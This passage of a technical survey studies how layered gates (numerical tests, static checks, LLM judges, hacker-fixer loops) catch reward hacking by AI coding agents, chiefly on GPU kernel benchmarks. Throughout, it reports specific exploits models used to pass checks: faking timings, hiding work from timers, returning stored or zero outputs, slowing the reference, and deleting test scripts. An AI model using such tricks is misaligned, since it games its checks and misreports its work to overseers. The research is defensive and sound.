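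When judges give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, a designer can average them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze what averaging removes. Suppose each judge's score is the true quality plus an error $c$ that all judges share and an error $u_j$ of its own. For $J$ judges whose own errors are independent and equally large, the error in the average score has a variance of

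$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u_j)}{J}$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. Disagreement among the judges depends only on $u_j$, so it cannot be used to measure the shared error. If every judge overrates long answers by one point, the scores look exactly as they would if long answers really were one point better. Telling these two cases apart requires outside evidence. A stronger language model is a poor source of that evidence, because random noise in its scores looks just like an error shared by all the judges. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining two very different sources, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge.

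Selecting for high scores makes the shared error worse. If a system generates $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest average score across judges, that score exceeds the answer's true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, where $v$ is the variance of the error in the average score. This limit assumes that the errors are normally distributed with mean zero. With Kohli's correlation and 1,000 candidates, it is 3.7 times a single judge's typical error when one judge scores the answers, 2.5 times with nine judges and 2.3 times with an unlimited number. Reinforcement learning also favors answers whose scores are too high, although it doesn't simply keep the highest-scoring one.

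### Whether different kinds of gate overlap less

If judges share so many errors, a gate that works differently should add more than another judge, and Yang's results support this. The rule-based gate in that study was a set of 174 text patterns. Yang ran it and four language-model judges on 560 actions that a gate should block:

| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Missed by both | Prediction from independence |
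|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |

Yang converts such figures into the number of independent gates that would perform equally well. When escalations count as misses, any two judges together are equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent gates, while the rules combined with one judge are equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.1. A judge from another developer overlapped with the existing judges about as much as they overlapped with each other.

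A gate's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the combination. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule-based gate's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught no actions that a panel of three judges had missed.

These results don't establish that rules and judges fail independently. Yang's formal tests for independence were inconclusive. On another team's collection of risky shell scripts, where every gate missed most cases, the overlap between rules and judges was about halfway between none and complete. Low overlap also isn't enough by itself, since the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in one of Yang's three collections.

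Nobody in the study was trying to evade the gates, and Gupta and Joshi also list combinations of judges as untested in reinforcement learning. Text patterns are much simpler than proofs, so the result may not carry over to GPU kernels. For kernels, a designer would need to know the share of exploits that a proof checker, a numerical test and a judge all accept, measured on the same submissions.

Even those three probably overlap somewhat. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that deliberately basing safety systems on different physical measurements doesn't guarantee that their design errors are independent. The gates for a GPU kernel can share a source of error too. If the PyTorch reference is wrong, a numerical test compares outputs with wrong answers, an equivalence checker proves agreement with the faulty reference, and a judge may take that reference as the definition of the task.

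Repairs can increase the overlap between the gates' failures. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, study how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Similarly, patching every gate against the same list of known exploits could leave them all open to the same unknown exploits.

### Base rates and the direction of training

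What a verdict means also depends on how common exploits are. Let $e$ be the share of exploits among submissions, $m$ the share of exploits that the combined gates accept, and $f$ the share of honest work that they refuse. Leaving aside honest failures, the share of exploits among accepted submissions is

$$P(\text{exploit} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{e\,m}{e\,m + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

The table uses the invented case with three gates, so $m$ is 5.01%. It assumes that each gate independently refuses 5% of honest work, so $f$ is 14.3%.

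| Exploits among submissions | Exploits among accepted work | Honest work among refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% | 94% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 57% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 13% |
| 90% | 34% | 2% |

When exploits are rare, nearly everything the gates accept or refuse is honest, so penalizing every refusal would mostly punish good work. When exploits are common, refusals are reliable but acceptances are not. If the gates' errors were independent, the 34% in the last row would be only about 1%, so the overlap in their errors matters most when exploits are common.

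Training can change both $e$ and $m$. When all the gates must accept, training reinforces only the exploits that every gate misses. In the invented case, the shared weakness accounts for 5% of exploits before checking, 51% of those that get past one gate, and 99.8% of those that get past three. Adding gates therefore reduces the number of rewarded exploits but concentrates the reward on those that no gate can catch.

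If the exploits that pass every gate grew from 5% to 50% of all exploits, three unchanged gates would accept half of the exploits they checked. Measurements of overlap on a fixed collection, such as Yang's, can't rule this out.

Extra gates can still prevent exploitation if the policy rarely or never produces an exploit that passes them all.

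## Layered gates in use: what the measurements show

Measuring how much an extra gate helps in practice requires recording what each gate catches and checking by hand what gets past all of them. Few developers of published systems do both. Most of the evidence comes from work on GPU kernels, where developers usually combine a numerical test with a learned judge and static checks, which analyze code without running it.

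### Runtime checks and a judge

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) presents 235 GPU programming problems from NVIDIA. A language model reads the source code of every submission before it runs. The numerical test then compares outputs on several sets of random inputs, with a tolerance fitted to each workload. It also rejects an all-zero output if the reference output isn't trivial, which would stop the zero-filled softmax that passes KernelBench. Other checks protect the timer by counting running threads and confirming that the timing functions haven't been changed. They also move the inputs to new memory addresses before each timed run, so that a submission can't recognize them and return a stored answer.

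Together, the checks and the judge rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of about 4,060:

| Exploit | Rejected | Share of all submissions | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes in lower precision than the task specifies | 259 | 6.4% | Tighter tolerances |
| Replaces the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Check on the functions' addresses |
| Moves work to a queue that the timer doesn't track | 100 | 2.5% | Ban on extra queues |
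| Returns a stored output during timing | 67 | 1.6% | New input addresses; judge |
| Three rarer kinds | 29 | 0.7% | Thread count; repeated tests; judge |

Lowered precision makes up 44% of the rejections and is the most debatable category. Lin and colleagues allow it when the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance, so the count depends partly on the tolerance they chose. Without this category, the rejection rate falls to about 8%. Another 40% of the rejections involve the timing functions or an untracked queue, which no proof about a program's output would address.

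The total combines the judge's catches with those of the runtime checks, so it doesn't show how much the judge added. The judge is the only listed defense against just one of the rarer exploits. It can read only source code, so it can't read the compiled machine code that some agents embedded in their submissions as encoded text.

People reviewed only the submissions that might become new speed baselines. The 14.5% is therefore a rejection rate, which leaves out exploits that every gate missed and may include some honest submissions. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on extra queues also rules out a legitimate way to run work in parallel, though they expect large kernels to lose little from it.

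### Limits set by the hardware

A GPU can do only so much arithmetic and move only so much data per second, which gives a lower bound on any kernel's running time:

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bytes per second}}\right)$$

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers, which takes 137 billion operations and moves about 96 megabytes. On an NVIDIA H100, the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and the data transfer at least 0.029, so any measured time below 0.138 milliseconds must be wrong.

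The same calculation exposes the ReLU shortcut that returned its input unchanged. A real ReLU on that task reads and writes 12.9 gigabytes, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200 that Zhang, Yu and colleagues used. The shortcut's 374-fold speedup could be genuine only if PyTorch took at least a second to do the same work.

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), a company's account of its own agent, describes a similar case. A kernel combining a matrix multiplication with softmax appeared to run 104 times faster than PyTorch but was reading garbage from memory. Its implied speed was far above the hardware's peak, yet the kernel passed the company's checks until the company required repeated runs to give the same output.

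Hardware limits catch only extreme cases. The faulty softmax that handled blocks of 1,024 entries separately had a quite plausible speedup of 1.741 times. The limits can also flag correct work. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found three KernelBench tasks whose correct output is always zero, including one that subtracts a number from itself. GPT-5.5 used this to write kernels that just return zeros, with speedups of 34 to 235 times. Lin and colleagues' tool calculates its limits from input sizes, so it could mark such kernels as impossibly fast even though they are correct on every input. A time below the limit is a good reason to inspect a submission, but it isn't proof of cheating.

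### Counting exploits before and after a new gate

KernelBot hosts open GPU programming competitions, and its evaluation code is public. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe a defense they added during three of these competitions. It combines static rules written by experts, conservative hardware limits and a judge that can use tools. The judge's high-confidence findings of exploits become fixed rules.

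The share of submissions that were hacked fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) before the change to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) afterwards. The competitors were real people and agents with a reason to win, so these results are better evidence about determined cheating than a test with planted bugs.

The cause of the drop is less clear. Competitors may have cheated less because they expected to be caught, or they may have switched to exploits that the detector misses. If the counts come from the same detector, both explanations would produce the same figures. If competitors had kept cheating in 3.45% of submissions, the second period would have contained about 1,410 exploits, and a detector that caught only 11% of them would have reported the same 152. The mix of competitors could also have changed between the periods.

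Counting submissions adds to the uncertainty, because an agent can submit hundreds of variants of one idea. A few competitors who stopped using one exploit could account for much of the decline. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) deals with this by labeling each exploit as original or inherited from an earlier attempt.

A better test would have people read a random sample of accepted submissions from both periods without knowing which period each came from. If they found no exploits among 1,000 accepted submissions from the second period, the true rate for that period would very likely be below 0.3%. Running the final set of rules over both periods would take less work and would apply the same standard to each, but it would still miss exploits that the rules don't cover.

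Rules made from a judge's findings are cheap to run, give the same answer every time and can't be swayed by a persuasive comment. But they mostly catch exploits that the judge would have caught anyway, so they save money without adding much coverage. The released package, *KernelGuard*, is a rule-based detector that can also audit its rules against a collection of reviewed submissions. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) automates the repair of weak gates more generally.

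### Checking that the new kernel does any work

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, used layered gates inside a training run. A submission had to compile and match the reference to within $10^{-3}$. It also had to pass a static check, and GPT-5 then judged the submissions that passed. A failure at the static check set the reward to zero. A correct kernel that ran $s$ times as fast as the output of PyTorch's compiler earned

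$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-0.8)}}$$

This formula creates an incentive to call PyTorch's own operation instead of writing a kernel. Without checks, a submission that did so and matched the compiler's speed would earn 0.55, while a genuine kernel running at half that speed would earn 0.43.

The static check starts where the program starts, follows every name that the code refers to, and requires at least one new GPU kernel among them. Tehrani and colleagues found six kinds of exploit. Going by how the check works, it should catch only two of them:

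| Exploit | Static check |
|---|---|
| Calls PyTorch's operation and contains no new kernel | Catches |
| Defines a new kernel but never refers to it | Catches, unless the code uses another new kernel |
| Lets PyTorch compute the answer, then copies it with a new kernel | Misses |
| Uses new kernels only to add zeros or multiply by ones | Misses |
| Runs a new kernel and ignores its result | Misses |
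| Puts the new kernel in a branch that never runs | Misses |

The other four depend on the judge, whose prompt lists the known kinds and includes a label for unfamiliar ones. A profiler records what the GPU actually ran, so it would also expose a kernel in a branch that never runs. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* flags a submission when every kernel in the profiler's log comes from a standard library. *KernelGenBench* (2026) starts with a static scan for forbidden calls, but one of its later layers needs profiling tools that work only on NVIDIA hardware, so submissions for other chips face fewer checks.

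Training raised the share of 264 problems that GPT-5 solved in one attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%, and the share on which it beat PyTorch's compiler from 14.8% to 21.8%. These figures compare the trained model with the untrained one, so they don't isolate the gates' effect. Measuring that would require training another copy without the gates and having people inspect both models' work. The judge was the same model that training started from, so it and the trained model may share some blind spots.

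### Two judges reading the kernels that passed

Zhang, Yu and colleagues' audit of KernelBench-Verified shows most clearly what gets past a numerical test. They collected 453 kernels that passed tests on hidden input distributions and still ran faster than PyTorch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each read the reference program, the kernel and its measured performance to judge whether the kernel was legitimate.

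| | Claude flagged it | Claude didn't |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5 flagged it** | 6 | 34 |
| **GPT-5.5 didn't** | 8 | 405 |

The judges agreed on 91% of the kernels, mostly because both cleared nearly all of them. Cohen's kappa is only about 0.18, which means their agreement was not far above chance. Zhang, Yu and colleagues manually reviewed the six kernels that both judges had flagged and concluded that four were real exploits and two were legitimate.

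The most instructive exploit is a hinge loss, a measure of prediction error, written by Kimi K2.6. The task has a square matrix of predictions $p_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, with $N = 32{,}768$ rows and columns, and a list of targets $t_j$ that are each +1 or −1. The correct answer is a single number:

$$L = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\max(0,\ 1 - p_{ij}\,t_j)$$

The kernel multiplied each prediction by the target for its row, $t_i$, instead of the target for its column, $t_j$. With these inputs, $1 - p_{ij}t_j$ is never negative, so the maximum has no effect and the error is

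$$L_{\text{wrong}} - L = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,(t_j - t_i)$$

Both versions use the same list of targets, and the predictions are random numbers unrelated to them. The positive and negative terms therefore almost cancel. The remainder is typically $\sqrt{1/6}/N$, or about $1.2\times10^{-5}$. The test's tolerance is about $2\times10^{-3}$, 160 times larger.

The hidden distributions don't expose the mistake. Tripling the predictions and targets raises the typical error only to about $6\times10^{-5}$. Shrinking them brings both the right and the wrong answer close to 1. Negating them changes nothing, because the two minus signs cancel in the product. A 32 × 32 matrix would usually expose the mistake, with a typical error of 0.013, but KernelBench-Verified keeps the sizes fixed. An exact checker that compared the two formulas would refute the kernel at any size. Both judges found the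 mistake by reading which index the code used.

The other three exploits are weaker cases:

- A cumulative product by GPT-5.5 stops multiplying once the running product reaches exactly zero and leaves the rest of the row at zero.
- A network layer by Gemini 3 Flash replaces a computed length with the constant $\sqrt{32}$. This is right unless one of the layer's 32 clusters is empty.
- A recurrent network by Claude Sonnet 4.6 starts from zeros, while the reference starts from random numbers. After 512 steps, the difference is below the tolerance.

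Claude's explanation for flagging the cumulative product was wrong. The explanation was that the kernel would leave incorrect zeros on rows whose product never reaches zero, but the loop never stops early on those rows. Once a product does reach zero, multiplying it by any finite number still gives zero, so the kernel is right for all finite inputs. GPT-5.5 correctly identified that a NaN or infinity later in the row should change the answer. The kernel does differ from PyTorch in that case, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe most of GPT-5.5's 34 lone flags as similar edge cases and call those arguable. They also consider the recurrent network borderline. Of the four kernels, only the hinge loss computes something plainly different from what the task specifies on ordinary inputs.

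Claude alone flagged eight kernels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe them as incorrect algebraic simplifications of an operation called transposed convolution, with errors small enough to pass. They don't count these as exploits, but the kernels are still false accepts and deserve more attention than they got. Adding the eight to the four raises the share of bad kernels among the survivors from 0.9% to 2.6%.

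One of the two legitimate kernels fixed a loop at 64 channels and the other at 128, matching the sizes in the task, as fast GPU code routinely does. Both judges received the same instruction to consider whether a kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs and not just for the tested shapes, although the benchmark doesn't require correctness for arbitrary inputs. A mistake in shared instructions can therefore lead two judges from different companies to make the same error, and requiring them to agree doesn't protect against it.

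Requiring agreement also lets a kernel through if either judge clears it. People could have reviewed all 48 flagged kernels with modest extra work. A random sample of the 405 that both judges cleared would have given some idea of what both missed.

### Why held-out tests added little in EvilGenie

Gabor and colleagues compared detectors on 154 hard programming-contest problems, where agents could read and edit the visible tests. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and also looked for edits to the test files. Language models judged the final programs, and a person reviewed whatever any method flagged.

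Fourteen submissions from three commercial coding agents passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were exploits, such as programs with stored answers. Three were partial solutions that worked only on some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Using the held-out tests to detect cheating would wrongly flag those four. The tests worked better as a gate, because a program that is too slow or mishandles an edge case doesn't solve the problem either.

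Held-out tests also missed three partial solutions by Claude Code, which passed every visible and hidden test. However, on problems with sound tests, no program with stored answers passed every test. Gabor and colleagues therefore suggest held-out tests as a first filter that uses few resources, for studies concerned only with clear exploits.

Looking for edited files was less useful. On problems whose tests were sound, Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script in five runs and edited it in another, but all six final programs were correct. Gabor and colleagues think the deletions came from training the model to clean up after itself. Rejecting these runs would have thrown away correct programs, although a developer might still want to discourage an agent from deleting files it didn't create.

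The judges appeared to do best. On the same kind of problem, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest program. But the two agents whose programs were used to score the judges produced only about four clear exploits on these problems. A judge that misses half of all exploits would still have a one in sixteen chance of catching all four. Nine other problems had faulty tests that rejected some valid answers. With those included, GPT-5 missed two of 12 exploits. Gabor and colleagues also couldn't review every unflagged program, so an exploit that every detector missed would probably not appear in these figures.

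This seems to conflict with KernelBench-Verified, where hidden inputs exposed failures on 14% of the tasks. Part of the difference comes from the order of the gates. If two gates catch the same 90 exploits out of 100, whichever runs second appears to add nothing. Gabor and colleagues asked what held-out tests add to a judge, while Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked what judges add to hidden tests.

Contest programs and GPU kernels also contain different kinds of error. A contest program is short, its answers usually have to match exactly, and a list of stored answers is easy to spot, so judges and held-out tests tend to catch the same programs. In a GPU kernel, a formula that loses accuracy on large inputs can look normal to a reader, while the wrong index in the hinge loss barely changes the output. The hidden tests in KernelBench-Verified also changed the range of the inputs, whereas Gabor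 and colleagues drew theirs at random from the original tests.

Results on longer programs suggest that EvilGenie may be an easy case. Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 repeatedly judge attempts to speed up existing software and, by majority vote, classed 30% of the attempts as exploits on average. Correctness tests stopped many of these, but 18% of all attempts were exploits that passed the tests. They tuned the judge by manually checking hundreds of the exploits it had found, which helps reduce false rejects but reveals little about the exploits it missed.

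### Order and cost

When every gate must accept, the order doesn't change which submissions pass, as long as each gate would give the same verdict in any position. It does change the cost. Suppose gate A costs $c_A$ per submission and rejects a share $r_A$, while gate B costs $c_B$ and rejects $r_B$ independently of A. Running A first costs $c_A + (1-r_A)c_B$ on average, and running B first costs $c_B + (1-r_B)c_A$. A should go first if

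$$\frac{c_A}{r_A} < \frac{c_B}{r_B}$$

The gate that uses less compute per rejection should run first. In an invented example, a static scan uses 1 unit of compute and rejects 5% of the submissions that reach it, a numerical test uses 20 and rejects 40%, and a judge uses 200 and rejects 5%. Running them in that order uses an average of 134 units per submission. Moving the judge to the front raises the average to 219.

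Real systems depart from this order for good reasons. SOL-ExecBench judges the code first, and one reason to do so is that a submission might tamper with the grader if it runs before anyone reads it. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes testing each software-engineering submission in a separate environment, so changes the agent made to its own environment can't carry over. A judge reads the code afterwards. In some of Beam's synthetic tasks, the agent and the grader originally shared an environment, but the developers separated them because sharing wasn't robust to exploits.

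During training, judging only the programs that pass the tests is usually enough, because an exploit that fails them earns no reward. Measuring how often a model tries to cheat requires judging the failing programs too. Two of Claude Code's three attempts to store answers on EvilGenie's sound problems failed even the visible tests, so a judge that read only passing programs would have missed them.

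*GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark for physics simulations on GPUs, uses static checks to enforce explicit rules, such as a ban on doing computation during memory allocation. Claude Opus 5 judges questions that need context, such as whether an agent used the internet. A simple scan of tool names first looks for signs that the agent delegated work to other agents. If it finds none, the judge doesn't have to consider that question. A run must pass all four of the audit's checks, and a missing verdict doesn't count as a pass. Otherwise, a run could pass because the judge crashed or timed out.

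Human review is the most expensive gate, so reviewers should mainly see cases where the other gates disagree, plus a random sample of the rest. That is practical for an audit of 453 kernels, but Beam's training generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. Sending even 0.1% of them to reviewers would mean more than 100,000 reviews. At that scale, reviewers can estimate the gates' error rates but can't correct most individual rewards.

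### Training with all three kinds

No published study appears to have trained a model with a proof of correct function, a numerical test and a learned judge together, and then measured what each one added. Each system below leaves out at least one of them or doesn't train a model:

| System | Proof of function | Numerical test | Learned judge | Trains a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOL-ExecBench | No | Yes | Yes | No |
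| KernelBench-Verified | No | Yes | Yes, in the audit | No |
| LARK | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-5 fine-tuning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shah and Shrestha's verifier | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| MusaCoder | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Tehrani and colleagues come closest. Their static check is technically an exact checker, but it decides only whether the code refers to a new kernel. Shah and Shrestha used their numerical and exact-comparison gates as a GRPO reward, with no judge. *MusaCoder* (2026) rewards speed only if a kernel compiles, passes randomized tests and doesn't fall back on PyTorch's own operations, and programs compute the entire reward. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) surveys GPU kernel systems as of November 9, 2026. Among those that train a model, it lists CUDA Agent, which uses automated verification and profiling, and TritonRL, which uses several layers of verification.

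Outside GPU programming, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model on rewards from the verifier for Dafny, a language in which programs carry their own specifications. By the final checkpoint, the training reward had risen to 0.752, while the reward on separate validation problems had fallen to 0.539. According to the paper, a rising reward may partly reflect changes to the verification problem that the anti-cheating checks miss.

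The compute required may explain why nobody has tried the full combination on GPU kernels. A small run of 150 steps, with 256 submissions per step, produces 38,400 submissions. Volta took less than three minutes per comparison, so checking them all would take at most 1,920 machine-hours, or about 19 hours on 100 machines. A well-funded laboratory could afford that, although Volta can't handle many kinds of kernel. GLM 5.3 averaged 315 million input tokens per proof with Zhang, Nie and colleagues' LARK. At that rate, the same run would need about 12 trillion tokens, so a designer could use LARK only on a small sample of the kernels that had passed every gate requiring less compute.

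## Attacking and repairing the gates before they are relied on

It helps to look for weaknesses in any gate before a policy finds them, for instance by asking capable models to cheat. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, from June 2026, describes such an audit of five benchmarks of command-line tasks for agents. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were told to pass each task's tests without doing the work. The models couldn't see the tests, but they found exploits for 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%.

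That count is a little uncertain because a learned judge decided which passing runs were exploits and the benchmarks share some tasks. The researchers checked the first 49 exploitable tasks by hand and found no mistakes. *Terminal Wrench*, which describes the same collection, reports 1,860 distinct tasks, 331 of them exploitable. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, count 409 exploitable tasks (22%) from the same 3,632 exploiting runs. All these figures measure whether a model can cheat when told to, not how often it would cheat unprompted.

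### The hacker, the fixer and the solver

The June paper then repairs the tests with a loop of three agents. Before the loop starts, the solver tries the original task up to four times, and the task drops out if every attempt fails. Each round has three steps:

1. The hacker gets up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task, with a summary of its earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop stops and labels the task robust.
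2. The fixer studies the successful exploit and edits a copy of the tests to block it. It can also decide that the hacker really did solve the task.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly against the edited tests. If it passes, the loop keeps the edit. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.

In the next round, the hacker attacks the repaired tests, so it has to find a new exploit. Each exploit it finds leads to a lasting defense, as with KernelGuard's fixed rules.

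Two additions help the loop find more exploits. The hacker can read the tests' source code for the first eight of up to ten rounds, and fixers working on different tasks can share repairs through a common pool. One hacker that had read KernelBench's code found that it could raise the measured speedup by slowing the reference instead of speeding up its submission, and it reached a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found this exploit.

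Gemini 3 Flash acted as both hacker and fixer. The researchers then tested the repaired gates with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts that passed | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks based on a known exploit | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without a hint | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

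### Why KernelBench was easier to repair

All 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks use the same checker, so a fixer's repair for one task helps the others. The final checker for the first task contained defenses from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Terminal Bench's tasks have separate tests, so a weakness in one often needs its own repair. Some weaknesses can't be fixed in the tests. For example, one task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the task's container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

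The known exploits also differed between the two benchmarks. KernelBench's 15 came from public reports, including some about exploits that models had discovered in training. People devised all eight of Terminal Bench's, which tamper with the programs that run the tests. The June paper suggests that current agents tend to miss such exploits because they require creative leaps. Attacks without a hint are closer to what a policy would try, and the loop cut their success on Terminal Bench by more than half.

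KernelBench's 0% attack success rate doesn't show that the checker would stop every exploit during training. An attack counted as successful only if it produced a speedup of at least 12 times. The faulty block-by-block softmax wouldn't have counted because its speedup was modest, although a training run could reward it. The researchers also generated the attacks once and rescored them against each version of the checker. That is a reasonable test of an attacker who gets no feedback, but a policy in training gets a reward after every attempt and can adapt.

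The label "robust" also depends on the hacker. When the hacker couldn't read the code and repairs couldn't be shared across tasks, the loop labeled KernelBench's checker robust by the second round, even though 52% of attacks based on known exploits still worked.

### When a repair blocks honest work

To save computation, the KernelBench run used the reference program in place of a language-model solver. The task instructions present a standard PyTorch function as the normal way to compile custom GPU code, but the reference never calls it. One repair blocked that function. The reference still passed, so the loop kept the repair, and the final checker rejected every honest solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 along with every exploit.

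One fixer noticed the problem when it tested the shared defenses on its own sample solution, and narrowed the repair. But later rounds copied the broad version back from the shared pool.

With the narrower repair in place, 94% of Gemini's honest solutions passed but only 22% of Opus 4.7's. A second defense, which ran each timed trial in a new thread, broke programs that set up their own connection to NVIDIA's matrix library, as Opus 4.7's often did. So even a language-model solver might miss a repair that breaks programs written in another model's style. The researchers eventually showed the fixer a failing honest solution and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed both defenses, after which 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Opus 4.7's passed, and the known exploits still failed. The KernelBench results in the table include this extra step.

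Terminal Bench had a language-model solver from the start, but its honest pass rate fell by 11 percentage points. The loop keeps a repair if one honest solution passes, so a repair can reject other honest solutions. In a task on debugging a logistic regression, the fixer added a comparison with the reference's gradients. This blocked programs that faked convergence, but it also rejected honest solutions that changed the objective, for example by adding a penalty for large parameters.

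### Wrong patches and wrong repairs

In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix real bugs in open-source Python projects, and their patches must pass the project's tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches for 49 of these tasks, using earlier failures to improve later attempts. At least one wrong patch passed on 14 tasks, which Rajan reports as 28.5%. In a second collection, R2E-Gym, wrong patches passed on 4 of 16 usable tasks, with one attempt per task.

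The SWE-bench sample covers only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rate could be different in the other ten. Running the tests confirms that a patch passes, but the main evidence that the patch is wrong seems to be that the model was trying to write a wrong one. This calls for caution because many of the apparent false accepts in Zhang's MBPP study weren't real errors.

Rajan also compared 134 models' scores on these tasks. On average, models scored 14 percentage points higher on the exploitable tasks than on others of similar difficulty, as expected if the tests are weak. But all 134 models were scored on the same 49 tasks, so a few unusually easy ones could affect every comparison.

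Rajan then tried to repair 11 tasks. A language model wrote new tests to block the wrong patches, and a learned judge read each test to decide whether it would work. According to the judge, this repaired 10 of the 11 tasks. But when Rajan ran eight of the approved tests, six failed on the reference solution. One was for a function that converts special characters into HTML codes, but it required the function to do the opposite. The judge had understood what the tests were supposed to check but missed that they were wrong or didn't run properly.

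Rajan's remedy was to run every new test on the reference solution before passing the test to the judge. The reference solution failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%). Such tests would reject correct patches in a training run. With retries, the procedure repaired 9 of the 11 tasks, compared with an estimated 3 without them.

Running a new test on the reference solution checks only whether the test wrongly rejects that one solution. The test could still reject other correct patches, as the KernelBench repair did. The judge still decides whether the test catches the wrong patch, although running the test on that patch would be more reliable.

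### Can weaker models harden gates against stronger ones?

A gate built today may have to withstand a more capable model later. Zeng and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the June paper's, studied this in October 2026 under the name weak-to-strong hardening. They used the smaller models GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra to repair gates, then attacked them with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

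The revised loop has two main changes. The tests now run in a separate container that receives only listed files from the agent's environment, and the fixer can shorten the list. Each repair must also pass three checks. A reviewer looks for changes that weaken the tests or alter the task, every saved honest solution has to pass again, and a new solver has to complete the task without help.

The table shows the share of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded at each stage:

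| Type of attempt | Original | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench: honest | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Terminal Bench: attack without a hint | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Terminal Bench: attack with known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Terminal Bench: attack with the tests' code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| KernelBench: honest | 98.7% | 100% | 98.1% |
| KernelBench: attack without a hint | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
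| KernelBench: attack with known exploits | 67.9% | 3.8% | 0% |
| KernelBench: attack with the checker's code | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |

Separation accounts for most of the protection against known exploits. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop on Terminal Bench without it, 82.0% of known exploits still succeeded. This probably helps explain the weak result in June, since all eight known exploits tampered with programs that the agent and the tests shared. On KernelBench, a separate container isn't enough because the checker has to run the submitted GPU kernel to time it, so Zeng and colleagues also moved the timing into a separate process.

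Attackers who could read the code still often succeeded. Given three attempts per task, Opus 5 succeeded at least once on 71.6% of the Terminal Bench tasks and 88.7% of the KernelBench tasks. A policy in training usually can't read the code, but it may learn much of what the code checks from the rewards for thousands of attempts.

On one KernelBench task, computing an average, the loop made five successful repairs. In the last two rounds, the hacker first returned correct results only when the checker inspected them, then stored one correct result and reused it. After the fifth repair, the hacker failed three times and the loop labeled the task robust. Opus 5 still got past the repaired checks by doing the calculation on the CPU, which the GPU timer didn't measure.

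Removing all three checks on repairs lowered the success of attacks with the tests' code from 63.1% to 57.5%, but it also lowered the honest pass rate from 91.2% to 71.2%. Removing only the saved solutions lowered the honest rate to 87.6%, while removing only the new solver left it at 91.5%. The solver caught one bad repair that 11 saved solutions had missed, but on average a varied set of saved solutions seems to protect honest work nearly as well without the solver. The KernelBench run in June had neither a varied set nor a language-model solver.

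The loop is cheap, at an estimated $1.45 in model fees per Terminal Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task. The June paper also argues, reasonably, that the hacker should come from the same generation as the policy because similar models tend to find similar exploits. This overlap would make the hacker more useful, whereas judges that share errors make a less useful panel. The argument still needs a test in training, which Zeng and colleagues leave to future work. Some exploits the hacker finds may also appear too rarely in the policy's own answers to matter, and the exposure measure of Lyu and colleagues estimates how often they appear.

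### Planted exploits as ground truth

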